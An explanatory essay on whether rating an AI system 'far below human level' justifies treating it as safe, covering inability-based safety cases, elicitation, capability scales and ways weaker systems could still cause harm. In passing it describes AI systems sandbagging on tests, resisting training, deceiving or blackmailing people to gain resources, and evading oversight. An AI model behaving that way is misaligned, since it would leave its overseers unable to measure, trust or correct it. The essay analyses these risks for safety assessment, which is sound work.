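# Judging whether an AI system is too far below human level to be dangerous

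## What the judgement claims and what depends on it

AI companies and the governments that regulate them have to decide which AI systems could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking critical infrastructure, or escaping their operators' control. One common reason for setting such a risk aside is that the system does the relevant work so much worse than a competent person that it seems too weak to guard against.

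*Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025), a commentary from Brookings, the American policy institute, applies this reasoning to the whole industry. Brookings argued that AI firms were "not very close" to building a system that could threaten us. It said that larger models and more training data had begun to bring smaller gains, and cited a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. It also saw no evidence that AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own, were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Brookings concluded that there was "plenty of time" to work out how to keep far more capable systems safe, and that policymakers should put most of their effort into more urgent harms. It still called building generally intelligent systems before solving those safety problems extremely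 risky.

Developers make the same kind of judgement about individual products. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, rates the risk from automated AI research as low. One reason it gives is that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". The card is dated 1 September 2026, fourteen months after the Brookings piece, and the person the AI falls short of is now a fairly senior scientist rather than an ordinary technician. By then, recent models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's AI research tests, and the company no longer gave those tests much weight. It based its verdict mainly on what its staff saw when they used the model in their daily work.

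Human level means performance equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks, so a claim about human level means little without both. Capability, in this field, means what a system can do when someone uses it well, regardless of what it tends to do by default. Mythos 5.1 is above human level by one comparison and below it by another. It scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology with images, while the experts who took the test averaged 0.221. But none of the specialists who probed the model for help with weapons rated it the equal of a world-leading expert, and the biologists' median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

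### Four premises

The verdict "far below human level, therefore safe" bundles four claims:

- The score premise: the system does worse than people on the tests that somebody ran.
- The elicitation premise: those tests brought out what the system can really do.
- The harm premise: a system that weak cannot cause the harm.
- The time premise: all of this will stay true until the next test.

All four have to hold. Someone who is 90% sure of each and treats them as independent should be only about 66% sure of the verdict.

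Most of the evidence Brookings offers concerns the score premise. It cites invented answers, failures on puzzles, and known weaknesses in planning and memory. None of this bears on whether better use of the same systems would have given better results. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computation and further training that testers use to get a system's best performance. Results depend a good deal on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Refusals can also mislead testers, because a model that declines a dangerous request gets the same mark as one that cannot fulfil it. For that reason, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its conclusions, but it also says that even experienced researchers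 can make mistakes when trying to get the most scientific help from a model.

Brookings supports the harm premise by reasoning that today's systems are narrow, so problems stay within particular domains, even when the consequences there are dire. Developers rely on this premise too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic started from the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and concluded that the risk of the model automating research of any kind was very low. The starting claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even a perfect survey would have supported only the score premise, so the conclusion that the risk was very low needs a separate argument.

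"Plenty of time" is the time premise stated without qualification, and it amounts to a forecast. Anthropic is more cautious, saying that its indicators of faster AI research lag behind events, so it would have difficulty measuring a very recent acceleration.

### The inability argument

A more exact form of the judgement comes from safety engineering, where companies in nuclear energy, aviation and railways write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for one particular kind of use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the arguments that an AI developer might put into one. One of these, the inability argument, is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if its developer published it and removed every restriction.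 The inability argument has six steps, each supporting one or more of the four premises.

| Step in the argument | Premise it supports |
| --- | --- |
| A red team (testers who play the attacker) lists the strategies by which users, or the system itself, could cause the harm | Harm |
| The team designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies | Harm |
| The system fails the proxy tasks, even after further training on them | Score, elicitation |
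| That further training reliably brings out the ability to do the tasks | Elicitation |
| The system will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, for as long as it is in use | Time |
| The red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as real users and the system are | Harm, elicitation |

A proxy task is a safe, measurable stand-in for a dangerous one. Evaluators use proxies because letting a system try to make a bioweapon, for example, would be irresponsible. To test whether a system could support itself on the internet and accumulate money, Clymer and colleagues suggest checking whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, using only a web browser. A system that cannot do this presumably cannot run a profitable online business either, and that assumption is the harm premise.

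The steps about further training are there because it is harder to show that a system lacks a capability than that it has one. A tester can prove a capability by demonstrating it, but to rule one out, the tester has to show that the system did not fail because of how it was prompted or because it was holding back. Clymer and colleagues' preferred check is fine-tuning, which here means further training the system on recordings of people doing the proxy task. If the system still fails, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods in the recordings. Reinforcement learning, which rewards success after the fact, gives weaker evidence of inability because it can only strengthen behaviour that the system already tries. Fine-tuning can also mislead, because the recordings may be too few or too alike, the training may go wrong, or the system may be able to do the task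 in a way that no person demonstrated. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training. The check assumes that none of these problems occurs, and Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers did not yet understand these assumptions well.

The last step in the table is probably the hardest to defend. No red team will think of everything. In particular, it will not find the best harness for every task, and thousands of users will keep building new ones after release. The proposed answer is a safety margin between the capability testers measured and the level that would be dangerous. Testers can estimate this margin by giving the system easier versions of the dangerous task and finding where it starts to fail. GPT-2, an early language model, had a margin so wide that no plausible harness would have closed it.

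These steps require the system to fail a task, and how well a person would do matters only if the task's designer includes a person in it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for cyberattacks. It starts with the least demanding ways of causing harm, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with anything worse. One example is a technical non-expert who uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The safety case then has to show, through practice break-in exercises, that the system does not raise such a person to the standard of a cybersecurity apprentice. A system could be much less capable than a professional hacker and still give that much help.

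The judgement has to be based on testing because nobody designs an AI model's abilities line by line. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that an engineer can use an aircraft's specification to argue that it is safe, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it.

### How much still rests on inability

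In late 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability arguments, whether or not they spelled them out. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) made the same observation a year later and warned that such arguments might soon stop working.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, reports that between May and August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Until then, they had said that their models lacked these capabilities. From that point, their claim that the models were safe depended on filters that block harmful answers and on security that prevents the models from being stolen.

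In 2026 the old generalisation holds only in part, and one document can reach different answers for different harms. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and relies on safeguards against that risk. It still argues inability for novel weapons, saying that the model rarely has new ideas, judges strategy badly and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. It also argues inability for automated AI research. This is one company's system card, but it fits the shift at the other three companies. Developers now argue inability at the higher thresholds, where systems are compared with leading specialists and good tests are scarcest. Clymer and colleagues expected something like this. They rated the argument strong for weak systems but poor at scaling, because any system able to automate half of all cognitive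 work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

### What a verdict of "far below" permits

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published policies on how they will test for severe risks and what protections they will apply. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, since superseded, the protections included security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), filters against misuse, and automated monitoring for deceptive behaviour. If a model is judged to fall below the threshold, the developer may not have to apply these measures, although Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

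Public release is the most visible step such a finding allows. Use inside the company also matters, because staff may give a seemingly harmless model access to code and servers with little supervision. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues stress in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that some harms could happen before any public release. In one of their scenarios, a system with very dangerous hacking abilities is rated "medium risk" because it underperformed on purpose.

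The judgement also reduces later testing. Anthropic says that for models that do not push the frontier, it may skip the most laborious investigations, such as uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the AI system than without it. Its reason, that such trials would be unlikely to change the assessment, is sensible. But skipping them leaves less evidence that could overturn an early impression that a model is weak.

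Other firms rely on the developer's judgement without seeing the reasoning behind it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. It finds that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, and that developers do not currently supply one.

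### The cost of each error

Suppose a system judged too weak to be dangerous has a probability *p* of being dangerous after all, in which case it would do harm *H* that safeguards costing *C* would have prevented. The safeguards are worth having when *pH* is greater than *C*. If the harm is a thousand times the cost, any chance of error above 0.1% justifies them. This is why Clymer and colleagues want regulators to accept only lower probabilities for worse outcomes. In practice nobody knows *H* with any precision. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's own estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as highly uncertain because of a lack of historical data.

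*C* is easy to underrate. Anthropic concedes that the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless work, because it chose a wide safety margin while it improves them. In biology, it restricts research that could be used for good or harm, even though it judges the model to be below the threshold for novel weapons. One of its own exercises shows what such restrictions might prevent. Teams of biologists and language-model specialists used a version of the model without the usual safeguards to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and seven of the nine participants said they could not have done it without the model. That is their own estimate, not a measured comparison, but a needless restriction would affect people like them. Filters also misfire on trivial conversations. A reader of the AI Lab Watch post reported that Claude had cut off a conversation about a fictional galactic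 empire, apparently over the words "biological monitoring" and "enhanced".

In policy, attention to a remote danger takes time away from present ones, which was Brookings' concern. Goemans and colleagues accept the general point, and say that how much risk is acceptable also depends on the system's benefits.

The two errors also differ in how easily a developer can undo them. A company that restricted a harmless model can loosen the filters, as Anthropic did in part between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Wrongly clearing a model is harder to undo. The company can add filters later if the model runs on its own servers, but it can't reverse harm already done. If it published the weights, it cannot effectively take the system offline, Goemans and colleagues note, because anyone may have copied it. An inability argument for an open release therefore has to cover every harness and every round of further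 training that anyone will ever apply to the model.

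## Theory: whether general capability can be placed on one scale

Calling an AI system "far below human level" implies a distance as well as an order, so it requires a scale on which distances are meaningful. A race can illustrate three kinds of scale. Suppose three runners start at 10:00 and finish at 10:12, 10:13 and 10:30. Their finishing places form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. From the places alone, the last runner could have finished a second or an hour behind the runner before. The clock times form an interval scale, on which gaps can be compared, and the second gap is 17 times the first. But ratios of clock times are meaningless, because the clock's zero is midnight, which has nothing to do with the race. The running times of 12, 13 and 30 minutes form a ratio scale. They have a true zero, so the last runner took two and a half times as long as the winner.

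Calling an AI system "below" a person requires an ordinal scale that includes both. "Far below" requires an interval scale, and "half as capable" requires a ratio scale. People often treat numbers from a weaker scale as if they came from a stronger one. For example, the biologists who gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2 out of 4 were ranking it, so the rating does not mean that the model is halfway to the top.

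### Attempts to define general ability

The most general definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in 2007 that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Intelligence*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, objects that this wording is too vague to use, since it leaves open which goals count. Legg and Hutter's formula counts all of them:

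Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and one that takes ten more bits to describe than another has about a thousandth of its weight.

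This defines a number with a true zero, but nobody can compute it, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language for measuring program length, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Roughly, a system's score on a task is the skill it reaches, multiplied by how far the task departs from what it has already met, and divided by its built-in knowledge plus its experience. The measure is the average of these scores over a stated set of tasks. If one program plays chess as well after a thousand games as another does after a million, the first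 is more intelligent. The exact version also uses program lengths, so it has the same computability problem. It is also hard to say how much relevant experience a model has had when its training data include a large part of the internet. *Intelligence* also objects to using the measure to judge danger, because a system that can do a dangerous task is a risk whether or not it learned the task efficiently.

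In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which rate a system by performance and generality. Performance is a comparison with skilled adults. "Competent" means at least as good as the median, "Expert" means the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th. Generality is the range of tasks on which the rating holds. *Intelligence* estimates that the chess program AlphaZero beats everyone on about 0.01% of cognitive tasks, while GPT-4 beat roughly half of skilled adults on perhaps 15–20% of them. These ratings are useful because they specify the comparison group and the tasks. But percentiles are ranks, so the levels put systems in order without measuring how far apart they are. A percentage of all cognitive tasks also requires a complete list of them, which nobody has, and a rule for counting them, such as whether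 arithmetic is one task or four.

### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

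| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is informative, but the totals are harder to interpret. GPT-5's 57% depends on the scoring method, so it does not mean that GPT-5 has 57% of a person's intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system with 90 points but none for memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

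Psychologists validated these tests on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, treats it as an open question whether an adapted test item measures the same property in a machine. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory in general. A language model has the whole list in its input, so repeating it may be weak evidence of the model's other abilities.

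Even if one accepts all ten scores, the method of combining them can decide the verdict. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average lets strength in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. He replaces it with a family of averages, in which one raises each score to a power *p*, takes the mean, and then takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* punish weak spots more. For GPT-5, where he starts from a total of 58% rather than 57%, the results were:

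- 58% with *p* = 1, the ordinary average
- 50% with *p* = 0.5
- 16% with *p* = 0, the geometric mean
- 0% with *p* = −1, the harmonic mean

Fourati's own measure averages over this whole range of *p* and gives 24%. The 16% is an artefact of how he handles a zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces the zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the 16% would be 8%. To support his measure, he notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on his measure and on ARC-AGI-2 have no common unit.

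The choice of average also determines how fast a system seems to improve. Fourati considers a model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage instead of 0%. On the profile in the table above, this change would raise the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from zero to about 54%. Someone tracking the geometric mean would have judged the model very far from human level until one modest improvement brought it past halfway.

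Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats AI models as if they were people taking an intelligence test and derives the weight of each benchmark from the models' scores. He uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores along which the models differ most, and calls a model's position on that sum its *G*. On five benchmarks, the weights were almost identical (0.44 to 0.46), so *G* was in effect a plain average of the standardised scores. Among the 19 models with scores on all five, Krakauer set the weakest, Llama 2 70B Chat, at 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, at 100, which put GPT-4 at 58. The scale includes no human scores, so it doesn't show how far GPT-4 was from human level.

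### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The most widely used single scale for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It avoids defining intelligence and starts from benchmark scores, but benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by borrowing from item response theory, which lets schools compare pupils who sat different exams. Their equation is

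score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Nobody can observe C, D or α, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models and benchmarks that connect them. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and the current version gives each model a single figure and a range of plausible values.

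A benchmark's slope shows how sharply it separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. The same rise in score can reflect very different gains in capability.

Adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch therefore has to choose the zero and the unit, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, the ratio of two models' values doesn't show how much more capable one is than the other. GPT-5's value is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the index, but it was 35% or 46% higher, depending on the version of Claude, on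 the scale that Ho and colleagues used.

Epoch AI claims that its index is an interval scale. Its *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so that in theory a ten-point jump is equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points.

### Where the distances come from

Take three models that score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark with a slope of 1. To find their capabilities, one runs the equation backwards:

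C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

This gives −1, 0 and 2, so the second model is one unit above the first and the third is two units above the second. The data contained only the order of the models, and the sizes of the gaps came from the logistic curve that Ho and colleagues assumed.

They also tried a straight line that rises from 0% to 100% and is flat at both ends. It fitted the data about as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the logistic curve. If the step from 27% to 50% is again one unit, the step from 50% to 88% is 1.65 units on the straight line, compared with 2 on the logistic curve. This modest difference grows near the ends, where a further step from 88% to 98% is 0.43 units on the straight line and 1.9 on the logistic curve.

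The bottom of the scale matters most for judging a system "far below" human level. On the logistic curve, scores of 0.1% and 1% are 2.3 units apart, the same distance as between 50% and 91%. A score of exactly 0% would put a model infinitely far below the benchmark, so Epoch AI treats anything under 0.1% as 0.1%. On a test with a hundred questions, one lucky answer could therefore move a model the full 2.3 units. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which can make a model look further from solving them than it is. Few models do well on these benchmarks yet, so most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve, where very different difficulties predict nearly the same scores.

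If one drops the assumption about the curve and requires only that better models score higher, the capability scale becomes ordinal. It ranks models but doesn't measure the distances between them, because any stretching of the scale that keeps the models in order fits the data equally well if one bends each benchmark's curve to compensate.

A more general argument is that no measure of AI capability has a good vertical axis. A benchmark score has to reflect a skill, such as answering questions about programming, and that skill has to reflect something of practical importance, such as building software that works. Rankings usually carry over from scores to practical importance, since a model that answers more programming questions is probably the better programmer. But the sizes of the gaps between scores carry over only if both relationships are close to linear, and there is seldom any reason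 to expect that. In some jobs, a system that succeeds 90% of the time is nearly as useless as one that never succeeds, while in others, such as searching for a single working attack, a success rate of 1% may be enough.

Converting capability scores into a more concrete unit doesn't settle how far apart models are. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, through the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the capability score. On the capability scale, o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but when the scores are converted into time horizons, it is about one-seventh of the way. The models are in the same order on both scales, and neither scale is a better measure of how far o1-mini was from GPT-5.

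Estimates of the speed of progress also depend on distances, and so does the premise that there is plenty of time. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. The acceleration may be real, but some of it could come from testing models more on what they had just become good at. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024, and benchmark makers had begun to write harder tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Epoch prefers benchmarks on which the best scores are still well short of the ceiling, so its selection of tests changes as models improve. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on invented data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average.

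### What a single factor can predict

The best reply to all this is that a single number works surprisingly well. If AI skills were unrelated, models would rank differently on each benchmark. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. Benchmarks in different categories correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as those in the same category (0.79). Rank correlations use only the order of the models, so this evidence doesn't depend on the logistic curve.

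The single number also predicts how models perform. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues found that the capability score explained 85% of the variation in models' time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the median individual benchmark explained 62%. When they repeatedly refitted the model on random selections of benchmarks, the estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. They also checked for gaming by comparing benchmarks that developers publicise with other benchmarks. Models seemed 0.12 units better on the publicised ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

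Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Krakauer's results suggest how much this might matter. Across the 19 models from different periods that had scores on all five of his benchmarks, one component explained 90% of the variation, well above the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. When he used four benchmarks and compared only models from the same period, the figure peaked at 92% in 2023–24 and fell to 64% once reasoning models arrived. He acknowledges that the 64% is based on four models, too few to confirm a change.

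Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study found three in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another from the same year found only one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second component of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second are good at many-step tasks with tools and poor at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models tend to score high on it.

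On balance, one number summarises well how AI models differ from one another. If a new model has a low index score, it will probably do badly on a benchmark that nobody has tried yet. This supports the score premise, although more weakly for any particular skill than for the average. A safety assessor should worry about the exceptions, since Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own domain.

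These correlations come from comparisons among models, which have broadly similar designs and training data, so they don't show where a person would fall on the scale. Different tasks are hard for people and for models. Models that did well on graduate-level science questions failed some visual puzzles that almost any adult can solve, so no single value of D would describe the difficulty of those puzzles for both. One could give people the same benchmarks and calculate a C for them, but the result would depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

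### Uneven profiles

AI researchers call an uneven capability profile "jagged". GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage. How jagged a profile looks depends on the test, because people would look just as uneven on one built around what AI models do well, such as recalling facts from thousands of fields.

The invented system in the next table is better than a typical professional at three skills and worse at three. The professional scores 100 on each. The example generously assumes a ratio scale for every skill, which leaves only the problem of how to combine the scores.

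| Skill | System's score | Equal weights | Weights for desk research | Weights for a month-long project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual recall | 160 | 1/6 | 25% | 5% |
| Writing code | 150 | 1/6 | 20% | 10% |
| Reading and summarising | 140 | 1/6 | 25% | 5% |
| Remembering earlier work | 20 | 1/6 | 10% | 30% |
| Visual reasoning | 50 | 1/6 | 10% | 10% |
| Long-range planning | 30 | 1/6 | 10% | 40% |
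| Weighted average | | 92 | 115 | 53 |

With equal weights, the system is slightly below human level. It is well above human level for desk research and far below it for a project that it has to run alone for a month. All three verdicts are correct because they concern different work. An assessor could produce any total between 20 and 160 by choosing the weights.

Equal weights are no more neutral than the others, because they depend on how the assessor divides up the skills. If the assessor splits "remembering earlier work" into memory for facts, for events and for exact wording, and the system scores 20 on each, the equal-weight average falls from 92 to 74, though the system hasn't changed. Ho and colleagues note a similar problem with the Epoch index, where splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight.

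When skill profiles are uneven, even the ranking of systems and people can therefore depend on how the skills are weighted. A system is below a person under any weighting only if it is below that person on every skill that counts. GPT-2 probably was, on almost any list of professional skills. Recent models are not, so anyone who calls one of them "below human level" has chosen some weights, perhaps without realising it. The weights that matter for safety depend on the particular harm. Hendrycks and colleagues define an AI that could engineer a pandemic, or run a cyber campaign against critical infrastructure, separately from AGI, and they allow that such systems might arrive first.

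The profile can also change without any change to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a weakness. Developers put a whole codebase into a model's input because it can't form lasting memories, or let it search the web because its recall of facts is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as an illusion of generality, and point out that long inputs are expensive to process and fail on work that builds up over weeks. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to find out whether a machine has a mind like a person's, but an assessor of danger has to count the workaround, because the harm would be the same whether or not the system relied on one. Suppose a better harness gives the invented system a reliable file of notes, and its score for remembering earlier work rises from 20 to 80. Its average for desk research then rises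 by 6 points, from 115 to 121, and its average for the month-long project rises by 18, from 53 to 71.

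## Theory: whether a system below human level can still cause serious harm

The weak point of the harm premise is that an AI system far below human level may still be able to cause serious harm. A missing ability is reassuring only if the harm requires it. A language model that loses track of a novel's plot may still find flaws in software, and much of what people do well, such as recognising faces, has little to do with how dangerous they are. Great ability can also have little to do with danger. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from a research institute that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction, uses the chess program Stockfish as its example of a machine that pursues a goal relentlessly. Stockfish beats every human player but is harmless, because being good at chess doesn't enable it to cause serious harm.

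A machine may also do a job without the abilities that people need for it. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents, but they examined far more moves. Go programs strong enough to beat the world's best players had a weakness that an amateur exploited by slowly surrounding their stones. A tester who had found that weakness first might have concluded that the programs could not play at the top level.

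Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. They compare a dangerous AI system to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it in any ordinary sense, because it only has to get past the immune system. An AI system that copied itself and used up resources faster than people could respond might likewise be unstoppable without being generally intelligent. The analogy shows only that this is possible in principle, and Critch and Krueger judged the systems of 2020 too limited to threaten humanity's existence.

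### How a weaker system can compensate

Speed can turn a mistake into a disaster before anyone can correct it. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot intervene in time. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code, which was not intelligent but sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The case appears in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), in which six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not do severe harm by secretly working against its developers.

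A system that is cheap to run can try many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. But copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, so their attempts may not be independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model cannot do the task at all, and a 10% chance that it succeeds on each attempt with probability 10%. A single attempt still has a 1% chance of success, but 300 attempts have only about a 10% chance of at least one success. Repetition also requires a way to recognise success, and it works badly if failures alert the victim.

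Developers can run many copies of a model at once because training it takes far more computation than running it. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes millions of copies working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world may limit them. Both are describing systems with at least human-like skills. A weaker system could be just as numerous, but extra copies would help only with work that divides into pieces it can already do. Running a million copies of a system that cannot plan a long campaign probably would not produce such a plan.

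A system can also be outstanding in one dangerous field and unremarkable in others. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that Anthropic gave access only to a few major technology companies to limit the risk. Yet in September Anthropic rated a later model in the same line, Mythos 5.1, well below its own researchers.

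Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that biological and cyber risks will come before general intelligence. An expert who wants to make a new bioweapon needs only a model that is strong in biology, and damaging cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. The article predicts that if AI progress stays uneven, the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. It makes an exception for loss of control over AI, which it says does require general intelligence. That claim may be too strong, given how little intelligence Critch and Krueger's virus needs. The article's argument shows only that a narrow ability would be enough, so someone still has to test whether a particular model has it.

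Transformer's bioweapon example also depends on a human accomplice. The model supplies knowledge, and the accomplice, an expert, supplies the motive, the laboratory and the judgement about what to try next. A system acting on its own would have to recruit people. Cold Takes suggests that it could do this by deception, blackmail or honest promises of reward, and that its recruits could then rent servers and buy property for it. A weak system would presumably be bad at recruiting, but ordinary misuse doesn't require it to recruit anyone, because the person starts the project and picks the system.

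Finally, an organisation can give a system access that it could not have gained on its own. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could do severe harm only if it had a basic awareness of its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It included stealth because it held that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. As counterexamples, the reviewers cited Knight Capital and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In both cases, the software had privileged access and the usual checks failed, even though nobody was hiding anything.

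Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial minimum for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, so they do not show how much harm a deliberate saboteur could do. But the CrowdStrike case alone refutes the claim that ordinary oversight always prevents severe harm.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI capabilities to go on increasing indefinitely but think people can stay in control. They argue that safety depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. They think a capable AI system likewise becomes dangerous only if it gains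 power, and that society can prevent this. They also reject human level as the threshold for danger, but for the opposite reason: a system well above it could be safe if people limited what it could affect.

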